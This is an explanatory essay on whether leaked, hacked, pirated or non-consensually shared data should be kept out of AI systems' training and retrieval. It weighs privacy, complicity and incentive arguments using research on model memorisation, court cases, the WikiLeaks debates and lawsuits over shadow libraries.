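# Should leaked or illicitly obtained data be excluded from AI systems' knowledge?

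## What counts as leaked or illicitly obtained data, and how it reaches an AI system

Developers train chatbots, image generators and other AI systems on enormous collections of text, pictures and sound, much of it from the public web. Some of this material is online without the permission of the people it describes or belongs to. Hackers publish stolen databases, employees pass internal documents to outsiders, people post intimate pictures of former partners, and pirate sites give away books. An AI system can take in any of this during training or find it later by search.

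People disagree about whether developers should treat leaked or illicitly obtained data differently from other public data. The answer depends partly on which data that category includes and partly on what an AI system does with a document once it has it.

### What the term covers

Computer scientists faced a version of this question before chatbots were common, because stolen databases are useful for research. *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) defines such data as data collected through the exploitation of a vulnerability in a computer system, an unintended disclosure by the data's owner, or an unauthorised leak by someone with access. The 2015 attack on the crowdfunding site Patreon is a clear case of exploitation, in which the intruders released the entire site, including private messages and passwords. Other cases fit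 more than one category. In 2010 a group found that an AT&T web service would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who supplied the device's identifying number, and used it to gather 114,000 addresses. This was both an unintended disclosure by AT&T and the exploitation of a vulnerability by the group.

A recent unintended disclosure involved 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to models from several AI companies. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), researchers at the outlet Cybernews found 17.6 million of the company's files, totaling 22.72 terabytes, in online storage that anyone could open. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that anyone malicious had taken the files,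 which went offline after Cybernews contacted the company. On a strict reading of the 2017 definition, data exposed this way is of illicit origin only once somebody collects it.

Everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish these origins. Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, a case study of research on far-right extremists, point out that people describe data published without consent as hacked, stolen, breached or leaked. The paper reserves "hacked data" for data obtained through illicit access to a computer or network. A leak comes from a person who had access to the material but no permission to disclose it.

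The 2017 definition was written for research datasets, and it fits badly with intimate images shared without consent and with pirated (unauthorised) copies of published works, which AI developers also have to deal with. The clause about leaks could perhaps cover a former partner who posts an intimate image, since that person had access to it. But the clause is about an owner whose data got out, and the former partner may well own the file. Pirated copies fit even less well, because a novel on sale in bookshops contains no secret to leak. Thomas and colleagues discuss copyright and indecent images of children, but as legal risks for researchers and not as part of the definition. In what follows, intimate images shared without consent and pirated copies both count as data of illicit origin.

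Even this wider definition leaves out much contested personal data. For example, a pair of graduate students from Denmark scraped user data from OkCupid, a dating site, and released it in 2016, with usernames, ages, locations and details of sexual preferences. They argued that the information was already publicly available. Waldek and colleagues reply that the students confused data that people can access with data that is public by nature. *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorisation in language models, similarly argues that people keep some expectation of privacy over public information when developers repurpose it for training. A rule that excluded only illicitly obtained data would therefore still permit many unwelcome uses, and anyone who proposes it needs to explain why the data's origin should matter so much.

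### Five test cases

Data can be leaked or illicitly obtained through very different kinds of wrongdoing, and an argument that works for one kind may fail for another. We can test each argument against five hypothetical cases.

A hacker breaks into a clinic's computers, copies the patient files and posts them on a forum. The break-in is the original wrong, but the patients also lose some of their privacy each time another person reads a file.

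If an employee of a law firm copies documents that show public officials hiding money abroad and puts the documents online, the employee breaches a duty of confidence to the firm and its clients. Yet the documents are evidence of misconduct, and the officials arguably had no right to that secrecy.

*The password dump.* Criminals break into a shopping site and publish its customers' email addresses and passwords. This is intrusion again, but few people would want to read the data. It is valuable because it gives access to accounts. Passwords can also reveal things about their owners, as Thomas and colleagues note, because people build them out of personal details.

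One example is a sexual picture that someone posts of a former partner, who agreed to the picture but not to its publication. Posting it violates the person shown, regardless of who took it or owns the file.

A pirate site that offers a current bestselling novel as a free download infringes the copyright holder's exclusive right to make and distribute copies.

The novel differs from the other four examples because its content is public and the wrong lies in the copying. Anyone can buy and read the book without wronging the author, and a developer could avoid the fault by paying for a licence. The clinic records involve a different wrong, which is that their content reaches people who should not have it. A paraphrase of a diagnosis does much the same damage as a scan of the page, and paying the hacker for the file would not undo it. The password dump, the intimate image and the law-firm files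 involve the same wrong as the clinic records, although the public has a competing claim to see the law-firm files.

An AI developer does not commit the original act in any of these cases, although one that downloads the pirated novel makes another copy. The developer usually becomes involved later, by one of four routes.

### Four routes into an AI system

**Pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training, takes in the most data. The model learns from a very large body of text or images. A crawler, a program that follows links, saves copies of the web pages it finds. The developer removes duplicates, filters the rest for quality and safety, and breaks the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely next time.

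OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* reports that the company's datasets contain trillions of tokens. Its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* also reports more than a million hours of publicly available video for that model. Collections that large can't be inspected by hand, so whatever keeps the clinic records out has to be largely automatic.

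Anthropic (2026) states in its summary of training content for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may come across most forms of publicly available online data but respect paywalls and password protection. Those limits protect the clinic's own server, but not a copy that somebody has reposted on an open page. The repost may also have lost its provenance, the record of where an item came from and how someone obtained it. Such copies can stay online for years. The customer database that hackers took from the infidelity site Ashley Madison in 2015 was still online when Waldek and colleagues wrote ten years later.

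**Later training**, known as fine-tuning, uses smaller datasets chosen for a purpose. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations now routinely fine-tune models on patient records, hiring files, student essays and support tickets. A security company that fine-tunes a model on the password dump to recognise weak passwords knows what data it is using, while a developer whose crawler collected the same dump along with billions of other pages may not know it is there.

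**Retrieval** needs no training. When a user asks a question, the system searches the web or a stored collection and gives the model the text of the best matches along with the question. The model uses that text to write its answer. A file can therefore affect answers within hours of being posted, and it stops affecting them when the search no longer finds it.

Accidentally exposed data can spread this way too, because search engines index whatever is publicly accessible. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, from Today's General Counsel, reports that an unprotected database belonging to the app maker Vyro AI may have been exposed for months after search engines indexed it. Cox (2026) reported in *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* that Google results showed many conversations and projects that users of the chatbot Claude may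 not have realised were public, including meeting notes and a tool for analysing medical bills.

**Upload** lets the user, rather than the developer, choose which document the model reads. A journalist attaches the law-firm files and asks for a list of the companies named in them, or a blackmailer attaches the clinic records and asks which patients are rich. The developer often can't tell how the user got the document. The text is available to the model for that conversation, much as a retrieved page would be. OpenAI counts information that users provide among its sources of training data, so an upload can also become training material. Uploads can themselves be leaked, as when 302.ai exposed files that included attachments from users' conversations.

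### What it means for a model to know something

When a document is retrieved or uploaded, the model can use its text directly while answering. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe this task as "reading, not recall". Knowledge from training is harder to identify.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains how a trained model holds information. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights. One can point to the ones and zeros that make up a file on a hard disk, but one generally can't do the same for a piece of information in a trained model, and even the people who built the model typically don't know where it is. The weights determine a set of probabilities for what comes next in a text. After the word "Harry", for example, a model gives some probability to "Potter" and some to "Truman"; the software picks one, adds it to the text and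 repeats the process. Saying that a model knows a fact roughly means that its weights make a correct statement of the fact likely when someone asks.

Memorisation is the extreme case, in which a model assigns such high probability to one sequence from its training data that it rarely produces an alternative. Getting a model to reproduce memorised material is called extraction, and researchers have extracted whole passages of published books.

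Much of what a model takes from its training data is more general. A model that has seen many sums can add two numbers whose sum it has never seen, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, set out to separate that kind of learning from the storage of particular items. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for the general pattern. In simplified form, the amount memorised about an item *x*, in bits, is

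$$m(x)=\max\{0,\ \log_2 p_{\text{trained}}(x)-\log_2 p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}$$

where *p* is the probability that each model gives to the item. Suppose the reference model, asked for the diagnosis of a named patient at the clinic, gives the right one a chance of 1 in 1,024, and the trained model gives it 1 in 2. The trained model has then memorised nine bits about that patient. If both models give the same probability, it has memorised nothing, however good its medicine.

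Models can't memorise all their training data. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight, or about 3.6 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. They put the training text of one such model at about 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. The 3.6-gigabyte figure is an extrapolation, because the estimate comes from models with at most 1.5 billion weights. It is also an average, so it doesn't rule out that a model has memorised a particular patient's data.

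Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested something very close to the clinic case. They took real clinical case reports, attached an invented patient identifier to each, and trained models to give the diagnosis. Then they asked for the diagnosis given only the identifier. Medical knowledge doesn't help with that, so a model could answer reliably only if it had memorised which patient had which disease. In this and their other tests, memorisation kept growing well after the models had stopped improving on unseen examples.

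In another experiment, the models had to produce a reference number for each job applicant. When the number followed a simple rule, the models learned the rule and, if training stopped at the best point, memorised almost nothing. When the rule was too hard to find, they memorised each applicant's number instead. This puts the most sensitive details at risk of being memorised, because a phone number or a good password follows no rule that a model could learn. However, these were fine-tuning experiments, and *Hubble* cautions that memorisation behaves differently in pretraining.

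A model can thus learn general patterns from a document or memorise specific parts of it. From the clinic records, it might learn that two symptoms tend to occur together, which exposes nobody, or memorise that a particular woman has HIV. From the password dump, it might learn that people often end passwords with a year, or memorise one customer's login. From the novel, it might learn how thriller chapters end, or memorise a chapter nearly word for word.

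A model's output doesn't reliably show which of these has happened. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) stresses that memorisation includes links between a person and an attribute as well as exact wording, and that information a model does not readily output may still be recoverable. Conversely, a model that outputs something sensitive about a person may have inferred it from other public text without ever having processed the leaked file. Most people also use a finished product rather than a bare model, and Lemley and Cooper point out that a product may filter its outputs, so that users never see material the model has memorised.

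### Four positions

Some people think developers should keep leaked or illicitly obtained data out of training and retrieval because using it extends the original wrong. Others think that once the data is openly available, AI systems should be free to use it on the same terms as anything else online. A third group would judge each use separately, weighing its benefits against the harm to the people affected and considering what safeguards are in place. A fourth would allow the data into AI systems' knowledge, provided that developers limit what the systems output about it.

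## The case for excluding it

Four arguments support keeping leaked or illicitly obtained data out of training and retrieval. They have different premises, so a developer could accept one and reject the others. Most come from debates unrelated to AI, such as those over shop loyalty cards, compensation for slavery and illegal police searches, so critics can challenge whether they apply to language models.

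### Consent and context

The simplest argument for exclusion is that the people described in the data didn't consent to its use. The clinic's patients agreed to let only their doctors hold their records, so nobody else should use them. But politicians don't consent to news reports and restaurant owners don't consent to bad reviews, and few people think developers must leave those out. Anyone who objects to the stolen records in particular therefore needs to explain when a lack of consent matters.

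*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) offers the best-known explanation. It addresses surveillance in public, where older theories of privacy could not easily explain what was wrong with recording things that anyone could see. Nissenbaum argues that every setting has norms about how information should move, and that people keep their privacy when it moves by those norms. She calls this contextual integrity. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) explains that some of these norms govern what is appropriate to reveal in a setting, and others govern where the information may go next. For example, a patient tells a doctor about her body but not her salary, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

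*Trojan Horse*, a law article critical of the theory, lists five features that describe any flow of information: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). At the clinic, the patient is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, and the information is medical and passes in confidence. After the break-in, the hacker is the sender, the recipient is anyone with a browser, and the information passes by theft. Nissenbaum (2013) includes "steal" in her lecture slides among examples of transmission principles, next to consent, buy and sell. The theory therefore needs no special rule for stolen data, because theft is a transmission principle that the norms of hardly any setting allow.

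Applied to an AI developer, the argument runs as follows.

1. The patients gave their information to the clinic on the understanding that it would stay with the people treating them.
2. Moving the information against that understanding wrongs the patients, unless there is a good enough justification.
3. Posting the files on a forum doesn't change the understanding, because the posting was itself a breach of it.
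4. An AI system that takes in the files and repeats them to a user moves the information again, to someone new.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is hard to deny. If that premise were false, a thief could end the patients' right to privacy just by publishing their files.

It is less clear what the norms are and who sets them. If they are just what people do and expect, widespread use of leaked data can change them. Journalists, academics and security companies already read stolen databases, and people may come to expect chatbots to use them too. *Trojan Horse: The Danger of Contextual Integrity* argues that the theory would favour data-hungry corporations if it became a legal standard. This could happen if a company with a billion users changed the expectations by which a court later judged it.

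However, Nissenbaum only presumes that existing norms are right, and a new practice can displace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. This supports excluding the clinic's records, because medicine depends on patients telling doctors embarrassing things, and patients will say less if a chatbot might repeat them. The case for excluding the law-firm files is weaker. Lawyers keep confidences so that their clients can get honest advice, and helping officials hide money does little for that purpose. So contextual integrity gives a presumption against using leaked material that a good enough reason can overcome, which is weaker than a rule of exclusion.

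Nissenbaum's argument applies directly to retrieval, where the system gives users the document's contents. Training raises a question that her original examples did not, which is whether any personal information reaches users at all. If a model learns only general medical patterns from the clinic records, it reveals nothing about any patient, though the developer has still copied the files and its staff may have read some of them. But if the model has memorised a patient's diagnosis, it can reveal it to anyone who asks. The argument's force against training therefore depends on how likely the model is to memorise personal details, and a cautious developer may want to exclude the records because it can't know this in advance.

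### Renewed violation

A stronger claim is that each use of the material repeats the original wrong against the same victim. American law takes this view of images of child sexual abuse. In New York v. Ferber (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that such an image is a permanent record and that its circulation makes the child's injury worse. Congress declared in 2006 that every viewing is "a renewed violation of the privacy of the victims". In Paroline v. United States (2014), a man had pleaded guilty to possessing abuse images, including two of one victim. He hadn't made those images and was one of thousands of people who had them, but the Court held that he owed her restitution in proportion to his part in her losses.

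In 1991, during the dispute over data from Nazi medical experiments, the bioethicist Stephen Post argued that using such data without the victims' consent is "to violate the violated anew". Waldek and colleagues, who wanted to study the stolen databases of two far-right platforms, quote his sentence with the word "hacked" inserted but resist its conclusion. Asking for consent would have meant identifying the users, some of whom may since have left the movement, and contacting them about something they might be ashamed of. The researchers argued that this would do more harm than using the data without consent and protecting the users' identities.

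Almost everyone accepts that viewing abuse images violates the victim again, but few would say the same about reading stolen business records. If a hacker publishes a manufacturer's price list and a competitor reads it, the manufacturer may lose money, but it would be odd to say that the competitor had repeated the break-in.

Part of the explanation is that the original wrongs differ. Being looked at is part of the wrong done to the person in an abuse image, so each new viewer repeats some of it. The victim in Paroline described living in constant fear that someone would see the pictures and recognise her. The wrong done to the manufacturer was an intrusion and a loss of secrecy, and reading the list later doesn't repeat the intrusion. The manufacturer's loss is also financial, so money can compensate for it. There is also no competing interest to weigh against the harm of viewing abuse images,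 because nobody has a legitimate interest in looking at them for their own sake. Regulators, employees and customers, however, sometimes have a strong interest in seeing a company's internal documents.

On this explanation, the argument extends to an intimate image of an adult who never agreed to its publication. Medical records are an intermediate case. A patient may care a great deal about who knows her diagnosis, and each new reader is one more person who knows. The Ashley Madison hack shows how much damage later readers can do. After the hackers released the database, other people searched it for users to expose, and Waldek and colleagues report broken relationships, suicides, and imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality.

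The same database gives some evidence that not every use is a new violation. Waldek and colleagues found one academic article that analysed the data after removing identifying details, and it caused little controversy. They suggest that this was because of the researchers' care and their distance from the hack. The lack of controversy doesn't prove that the users would have approved. But if every use is a violation, then a statistical table in which nobody could recognise anyone is the same kind of wrong as outing a married man to his family.

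Training a system on an intimate photograph doesn't require anyone to look at it. If the violation consists in being seen, it may not happen until the system shows somebody the photograph. A defender of exclusion can answer that an image generator may use what it learned from the photograph to make new sexual pictures, and that the person in it could reasonably refuse to be used this way, even if nobody could recognise her in them. That seems right, but the objection is then that someone's body is being used for a purpose she rejects, rather than that she is being seen. This objection is much weaker for a diagnosis or a password, which the model might use only to learn a general pattern.

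### Complicity and benefit

The obvious defence for developers is that they didn't steal anything. Critics can answer it by showing either that the developer contributed to the wrong or that it owes something because it gained.

Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be causal, or at least potentially causal, so pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past may not qualify. Their 2013 book of the same title sets out the minimum conditions. The contribution must not be involuntary or accidental, and the contributor must know that they are contributing and that the other person's act is wrong, or be culpable for not knowing. The contributor doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's aims. Someone who gives Sam a match, knowing that he will use it to do wrong, is complicit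 even if they hope he fails.

This definition makes it difficult to call a developer complicit in the clinic hack. If the hacker posted the files in March and the crawler copied them in June, the developer's copying could not have contributed to the break-in. A developer can, however, contribute to a wrong that is still going on. A pirate site infringes copyright every time it hands out the novel, so a developer that pays the site helps the infringement continue. A developer that downloads the novel through BitTorrent, whose users pass pieces of files to one another, may also be distributing it if uploading is left switched on, which would make the developer a wrongdoer in its own right and so worse than an accomplice.

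Complicity also comes in degrees. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, Reagle lists factors that include the badness of the main wrong, how central and how reversible the contribution was, and how much the contributor knew. A developer whose crawler picks up one reposted file among billions of pages scores low on most of these. But it can't keep pleading ignorance if it could have checked for such files and chose not to.

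The argument from benefit applies even to those who contributed nothing to the wrong. In *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), Butt imagines four farmers on an island, each of whom needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. One works hard and grows 700. Another secretly tries to divert an underground river towards her own land, but ruins her own crop and one neighbour's, while a third farmer's crop doubles to 400 kilos. She then kills herself, leaving the other two to feed the neighbour who has nothing. The hard worker has the most to spare, but Butt thinks the farmer whose crop doubled has a special reason to help, because her extra food came from the act that ruined her neighbour. Some critics think it doesn't matter that the gain and the loss came from the same act. Duus-Otterström argues that it does in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (2017).

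Butt argues that if we condemn an injustice but refuse to reverse its effects because we gain from them, we undermine our condemnation.

The philosopher Robert Fullinwider objected to this kind of principle with an example. Your neighbour pays workers to repave the neighbour's drive, but an enemy swaps the instructions and they pave yours instead. Fullinwider concludes that you owe nothing, because you didn't ask for the work. Butt replies that you may owe part of the bill. If the job cost £500 and you would gladly have paid £200 for it, you can hand over £200 and be no worse off than if the enemy had never interfered, so £200 is the most you owe.

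A developer is usually in a weaker position than the owner of the driveway, because it chose to collect the data. Fullinwider allowed that people who knowingly and voluntarily benefit from a wrong may have to bear some of the burden. Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* attributes to Avia Pasternak the view that people who could have refused a benefit owe more than those who received it unwittingly or under duress. *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, by Goodin and Pasternak, adds that even people who couldn't avoid a benefit can do wrong by forming and acting on certain intentions to profit from it. On these views, a company that seeks out pirated books owes more than one whose crawler picks them up by accident.

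The developer of a model trained on the novel therefore plausibly owes its author something. The victim is known, and the price of a licence gives a rough measure of the gain. It is harder to work out what a developer owes the patients, because each file may add almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens, and the developer may not know whose files it has. Goodin and Barry argue in *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others* that such uncertainty doesn't cancel the duty. Their example is a man who discovers at fifty that his father bribed a Harvard official to admit him. They argue that he should give up what he gained, even if he can't tell which of 1,000 rejected applicants lost the place. If he thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the bribe happened, and his education was worth $100,000 to him, he could give up $30,000. A developer could apply the same arithmetic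 to sources it suspects but can't trace.

They also allow an exception that matters for AI. A beneficiary may sometimes keep a wrongful gain that has become inextricably mixed with what is rightfully theirs. A trained model is a strong example, because nobody can generally point to where a given piece of information is in it. But the exception has limits. Although the Harvard graduate can't return his education, he can still pay its cash value. Similarly, a developer that can't remove a novel from its model can pay the novelist.

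This complicates using the argument to support exclusion. A developer that leaves the data out from the start never gains from it, so it owes no compensation. Once the developer has trained a model on the data and sold access to it, deleting the file prevents some future gains but doesn't compensate the victims. Goodin and Barry say that beneficiaries should use the gains they give up to do that. A Harvard graduate who burned $100,000 in his garden would no longer be better off, but the rejected applicant would be just as poor. Refusing the benefit is therefore enough before training but usually not afterwards. Either way, the developer doesn't owe the rest of the victims' losses, which remain the thief's responsibility.

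Other philosophers would narrow the duty or drop it. Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing*, limit it to cases where keeping the benefit sustains wrongful harm. That would cover a model that can still reveal a patient's diagnosis, but probably not one that only became slightly better at medicine. *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?* argues that recent attempts to justify the duty fail. Unterreiner points out that the people who gain most from an injustice are sometimes those fighting it. An anti-smoking charity may raise more money when smokers die, and nobody thinks it should give the money back. He proposes that the beneficiary's motives should count. On that view, a security company that learns from the password dump how to warn people about weak passwords resembles the charity, unlike a company that trains on the dump to sell a password-guessing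 tool.

### Incentives to steal

The last argument is that AI developers who use stolen data make future theft more worthwhile, and that excluding the data removes part of the reward. This argument applies whether or not the use itself hurts anyone.

US courts have long applied a similar rule to evidence. In Mapp v. Ohio (1961), police in Cleveland had forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house without a valid warrant and found obscene material. The Supreme Court ruled that state courts, like federal ones, must exclude evidence that police obtain through unconstitutional searches. It repeated an earlier explanation that the rule deters such searches "by removing the incentive to disregard" the Constitution. The Court has since given more weight to the drawbacks of exclusion. In Herring v. United States (2009), officers had arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn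 but not deleted from its database, and found drugs and a gun. The Court allowed the evidence. It held that exclusion makes sense only when the misconduct is deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it and culpable enough for the deterrence to justify losing the evidence. By that standard, excluding chat logs that a company like 302.ai had left open by mistake would do little to deter anyone, though the users' privacy would still be a reason to exclude them.

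Researchers have struggled to establish how much the exclusionary rule deters police misconduct. Dallin Oaks reviewed the evidence in 1970 and concluded that it neither proved nor disproved an effect. Chicago narcotics officers whom Myron Orfield interviewed for a 1987 study described a real effect, including greater use of warrants. Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin (2003) compared states that Mapp had forced to adopt the rule with states that already had it, and found that crime rose where the rule was new, with burglary up by about 6 per cent. If that is right, the rule did change police behaviour, and crime increased as a result.

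Even if the exclusionary rule clearly deterred police misconduct, that success wouldn't transfer easily to AI. Police want evidence they can use in court, and the rule takes that away. A hacker who steals a clinic's files probably doesn't care whether a chatbot can answer questions about them. American law also treats stolen material differently when the government had no part in the theft. In Burdeau v. McDowell (1921), the Supreme Court let the government use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man and passed to it. A developer that finds a stolen file online is more like the government in Burdeau than like the officers who searched Mapp's house.

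Whether exclusion would discourage theft therefore depends on what the thief wants.

Thieves who want money generally sell data or demand a ransom. When they give a database away, a developer that downloads it pays them nothing, and they may already have sold it to everyone willing to buy. An AI system could still help thieves indirectly. A ransom demand works better when the victim fears that many people will read the files, and a system that let anyone search leaked files by name would add to that fear. This link is plausible but much weaker than a payment.

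Leakers often want an audience, and AI systems can give them one. The law-firm employee wants the public to learn about the hidden money, and a chatbot that explains the documents to millions of people helps make that happen. The former partner who posts an intimate image may want everyone who looks up the victim to find it. Excluding both kinds of material would discourage both kinds of leak, although many people would want to deter only the second. States that hack their opponents for political effect also depend on others to spread what they publish, so AI systems that repeat the material directly serve their aims.

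Waldek and colleagues mention the worry that academic use of leaked data encourages hacking, though researchers are a small audience for a hacker. The worry is more serious for the largest AI companies, which have far more money and many more users than any research group, particularly if they all use such data. One developer's refusal may achieve little if its competitors keep using it.

The clearest evidence of demand concerns shadow libraries, websites that offer huge collections of pirated books and papers. Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Charge Anna's Archive with Copyright Infringement* describes a lawsuit against one of the largest. The publishers say that Anna's Archive advertises to AI developers, offering high-speed access to its more than 140 million texts, and that it claims to have already given such access to companies in China, Russia and elsewhere, many of them AI developers.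 The site has an interest in exaggerating its customer list, so its claim is weak evidence about who got access, but the advertising suggests that it saw a market.

In an expanded complaint filed in January 2026 against the chipmaker Nvidia, which also trains language models, authors quoted internal documents in which a member of its data strategy team contacted Anna's Archive about using the collection for pretraining. The technology news site Slashdot reported that Nvidia asked about high-speed access, for which Anna's Archive charged tens of thousands of dollars. Anna's Archive warned that its collection was illegal and asked whether the employee had permission to go ahead, saying it had wasted time on other AI companies that couldn't get internal approval. Managers allegedly gave permission within a week. Heise's *Nvidia* reports that Anna's Archive then granted access to about 500 terabytes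 of books, but that the court documents don't show whether Nvidia paid.

TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Nvidia asked the court to dismiss the authors' claims as speculative and vague, arguing that contact with the site didn't prove infringement. PayAuthors' *NVIDIA says its lawyers disclosed a further download* (2026) summarises a later filing, in which Nvidia said its lawyers had disclosed another download, made after July 1, 2024, from a data source already part of the case. The public version of the filing doesn't name the source.

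The authors amended their complaint again in November. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Seeded Pirated Books and Shared Them With Adobe, Authors Allege* (2026), they say that code Nvidia handed over in June shows that it didn't disable uploading when it used BitTorrent. They also allege that Nvidia shared pirated books with business partners, including with Adobe through a project to extract text from 250 million pages, some from shadow libraries. In return, they allege, Adobe committed to using Nvidia's models in some of its products. The authors don't claim direct knowledge that Nvidia uploaded or shared their own books.

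If these allegations are true, the conduct went well beyond downloading something that was free anyway. A fee would help a pirate site keep copying, and uploading would help it distribute. The exchange with Anna's Archive also suggests that exclusion policies can work, since other companies' approval processes had apparently stopped similar deals. However, a rule aimed at this problem could be narrower than a ban on training, forbidding only paying for pirated copies or helping to spread them. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that a US court made a similar distinction in 2025, finding that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated ones was a separate matter.

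### Which cases the arguments cover

None of the four arguments covers all five test cases.

| Test case | Contextual integrity | Renewed violation | Complicity and benefit | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic records | Yes | Yes, if the system can reveal facts about identifiable patients | Partly; the gain from each file is tiny | Yes if the developer pays; weakly if the files are free |
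| Law-firm files | Only a presumption, which evidence of misconduct can overcome | No | Hardly; the officials have a poor claim to compensation | Yes, but exclusion would also deter useful leaks |
| Password dump | Yes | Weakly, and less once people change their passwords | Yes for profit; little for protective uses | Only if the developer pays |
| Intimate image | Yes | Yes, more clearly than in any other case | Yes, but payment wouldn't repair the wrong | Yes, if the person who posted it wants an audience |
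| Pirated novel | No | No | Yes, more clearly than in any other case | Yes, if the developer pays or uploads |

The case for exclusion is strongest for the intimate image, where all four arguments apply and the public has no competing claim to see it. It is also strong for clinic records that a system could link to particular patients. Only the arguments about money and distribution apply to the novel, and a developer could answer both by buying a licence. For the law-firm files, a supporter of exclusion has to rely on a presumption of confidentiality and on deterring leaks, even though such leaks may benefit the public.

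## The case for treating it like other public data

Someone can condemn the attack on the clinic and still think an AI developer should treat the files like any other web page once they are on an open forum. On this view, the law should punish the hacker, but making AI systems ignore what everyone else can read does not help the patients and leaves users worse informed.

Much of the argument for this view comes from a dispute over WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked and hacked documents. In 2010 it began releasing about 250,000 diplomatic cables between US embassies and the State Department. The soldier Chelsea Manning had copied them. WikiLeaks also released military logs of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Officials and academics had to decide whether to read documents that were still legally secret but available to anyone online.

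### After publication

Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter Secrecy News, thought the official position was a pretence. In *Govt Response to Wikileaks Said to Cause More Damage* (2010), he wished some official would admit that what any reader can discover "is no longer a national security secret". A Department of Homeland Security official who regularly received warnings not to read the WikiLeaks cables complained to him that "my grandmother would be allowed to access the cables, but not me".

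The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Nobody can undo the disclosure of the clinic's records. Excluding them from one chatbot's knowledge doesn't protect any patients, because the forum still hosts the records and the people who downloaded them still have copies.

Some American research ethics boards have accepted a version of this argument. In *IRB approach to data like Panama Papers / WikiLeaks / etc?*, a post to the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, a researcher described approval forms from several major US institutions. Their boards had exempted any data that people could download openly from the web, however sensitive or easy to link to a named person.

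Computer security researchers debated the point at a workshop in 2012, and *It's Not Stealing If You Need It*, by Egelman, Bonneau and colleagues, sets out the panellists' positions. David Dittrich, who sat on an ethics board at the University of Washington, held that private data stolen and posted on a public website "is still private data". He relied on a federal regulation under which information is private if a person gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that it would not become public. The regulation's example is a medical record.

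But Dittrich was interpreting a rule about when research needs review, and a review can end in approval. His argument, like the one from contextual integrity, shows that the patients keep a claim to privacy after the theft, but not that another use of the data hurts them.

Stuart Schechter, a Microsoft researcher on the same panel, gave an example in which it does. Suppose researchers find thousands of stolen medical records online and use them to build an algorithm that predicts who has a degenerative mental illness. Anyone could then run it on the records. Friends and colleagues might start treating an undiagnosed patient's every odd remark as a symptom. The algorithm would add new predictions to records that were already public. A chatbot with access to the records could make similar guesses for anyone who asked.

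The file may still do further damage even though nobody can recall it. The argument that the damage is already done is strongest for a document that everyone interested has read, such as a famous cable, and weakest for a file that few people have opened. Schechter thought public data should be exempt from ethics review only if its subjects had agreed to its publication. In *Analyzing the Ethical Implications of Research Using Leaked Data*, Boustead and Herr similarly advise reviewers to be "extraordinarily hesitant" to treat leaked data about identifiable people as public.

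### Leaks as the only record

Some leaked documents contain information the public could not get any other way. In *Who's Afraid of WikiLeaks?*, Michael (2015) argues that political scientists should use them for this reason, and that the ethical, legal and methodological problems are not serious obstacles.

One of his examples is the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries were negotiating in secret. In 2013 WikiLeaks published a draft of the agreement's chapter on intellectual property. Hundreds of markers in the text recorded which governments supported or opposed particular words. In a clause on access to medicines, one marker showed that only the United States objected to mentioning Chagas disease, a parasitic illness found mainly in Latin America.

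Michael, in *The United States is isolated in the Trans-Pacific Partnership negotiations*, counted how often each of the 66 possible pairs of countries appeared in the same marker in the leaked draft. Chile and Singapore came first, with 140 appearances. The United States appeared most often with Australia, but only 83 times, and 42 other pairs ranked higher. He concluded that the United States was relatively isolated, but added that it might already have settled the easier points with its partners, leaving only the hard ones in the draft. Outsiders could not have done this analysis from official sources, because the governments weren't releasing their drafts.

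Michael also used the cables to compare the US government's public statements about traditional knowledge, such as an indigenous community's knowledge of medicinal plants, with its private conduct, and found a significant gap. *The Perils of Self-Censorship in Academic Research in a Wikileaks World* (O'Loughlin, 2016) reports that the most comprehensive earlier count of deaths in Iraq included only 46 per cent of those in the war logs.

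Other political scientists think the cables are less valuable than this suggests. Darnton (2021), in *The Provenance Problem*, points out that diplomats write cables to win attention in Washington and leave out the most sensitive matters. He also examined 60 peer-reviewed articles that cited identifiable leaked cables and found that half cited just one. Many of those authors could perhaps have managed without it.

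Darnton advises using what reputable journalists report about a leak but not the leaked documents themselves, because editors have already checked the material and considered whether publishing it serves the public. A developer could follow this rule by keeping news stories about the law-firm files in its training data and search results while excluding the files. Users could still learn which officials had hidden money abroad.

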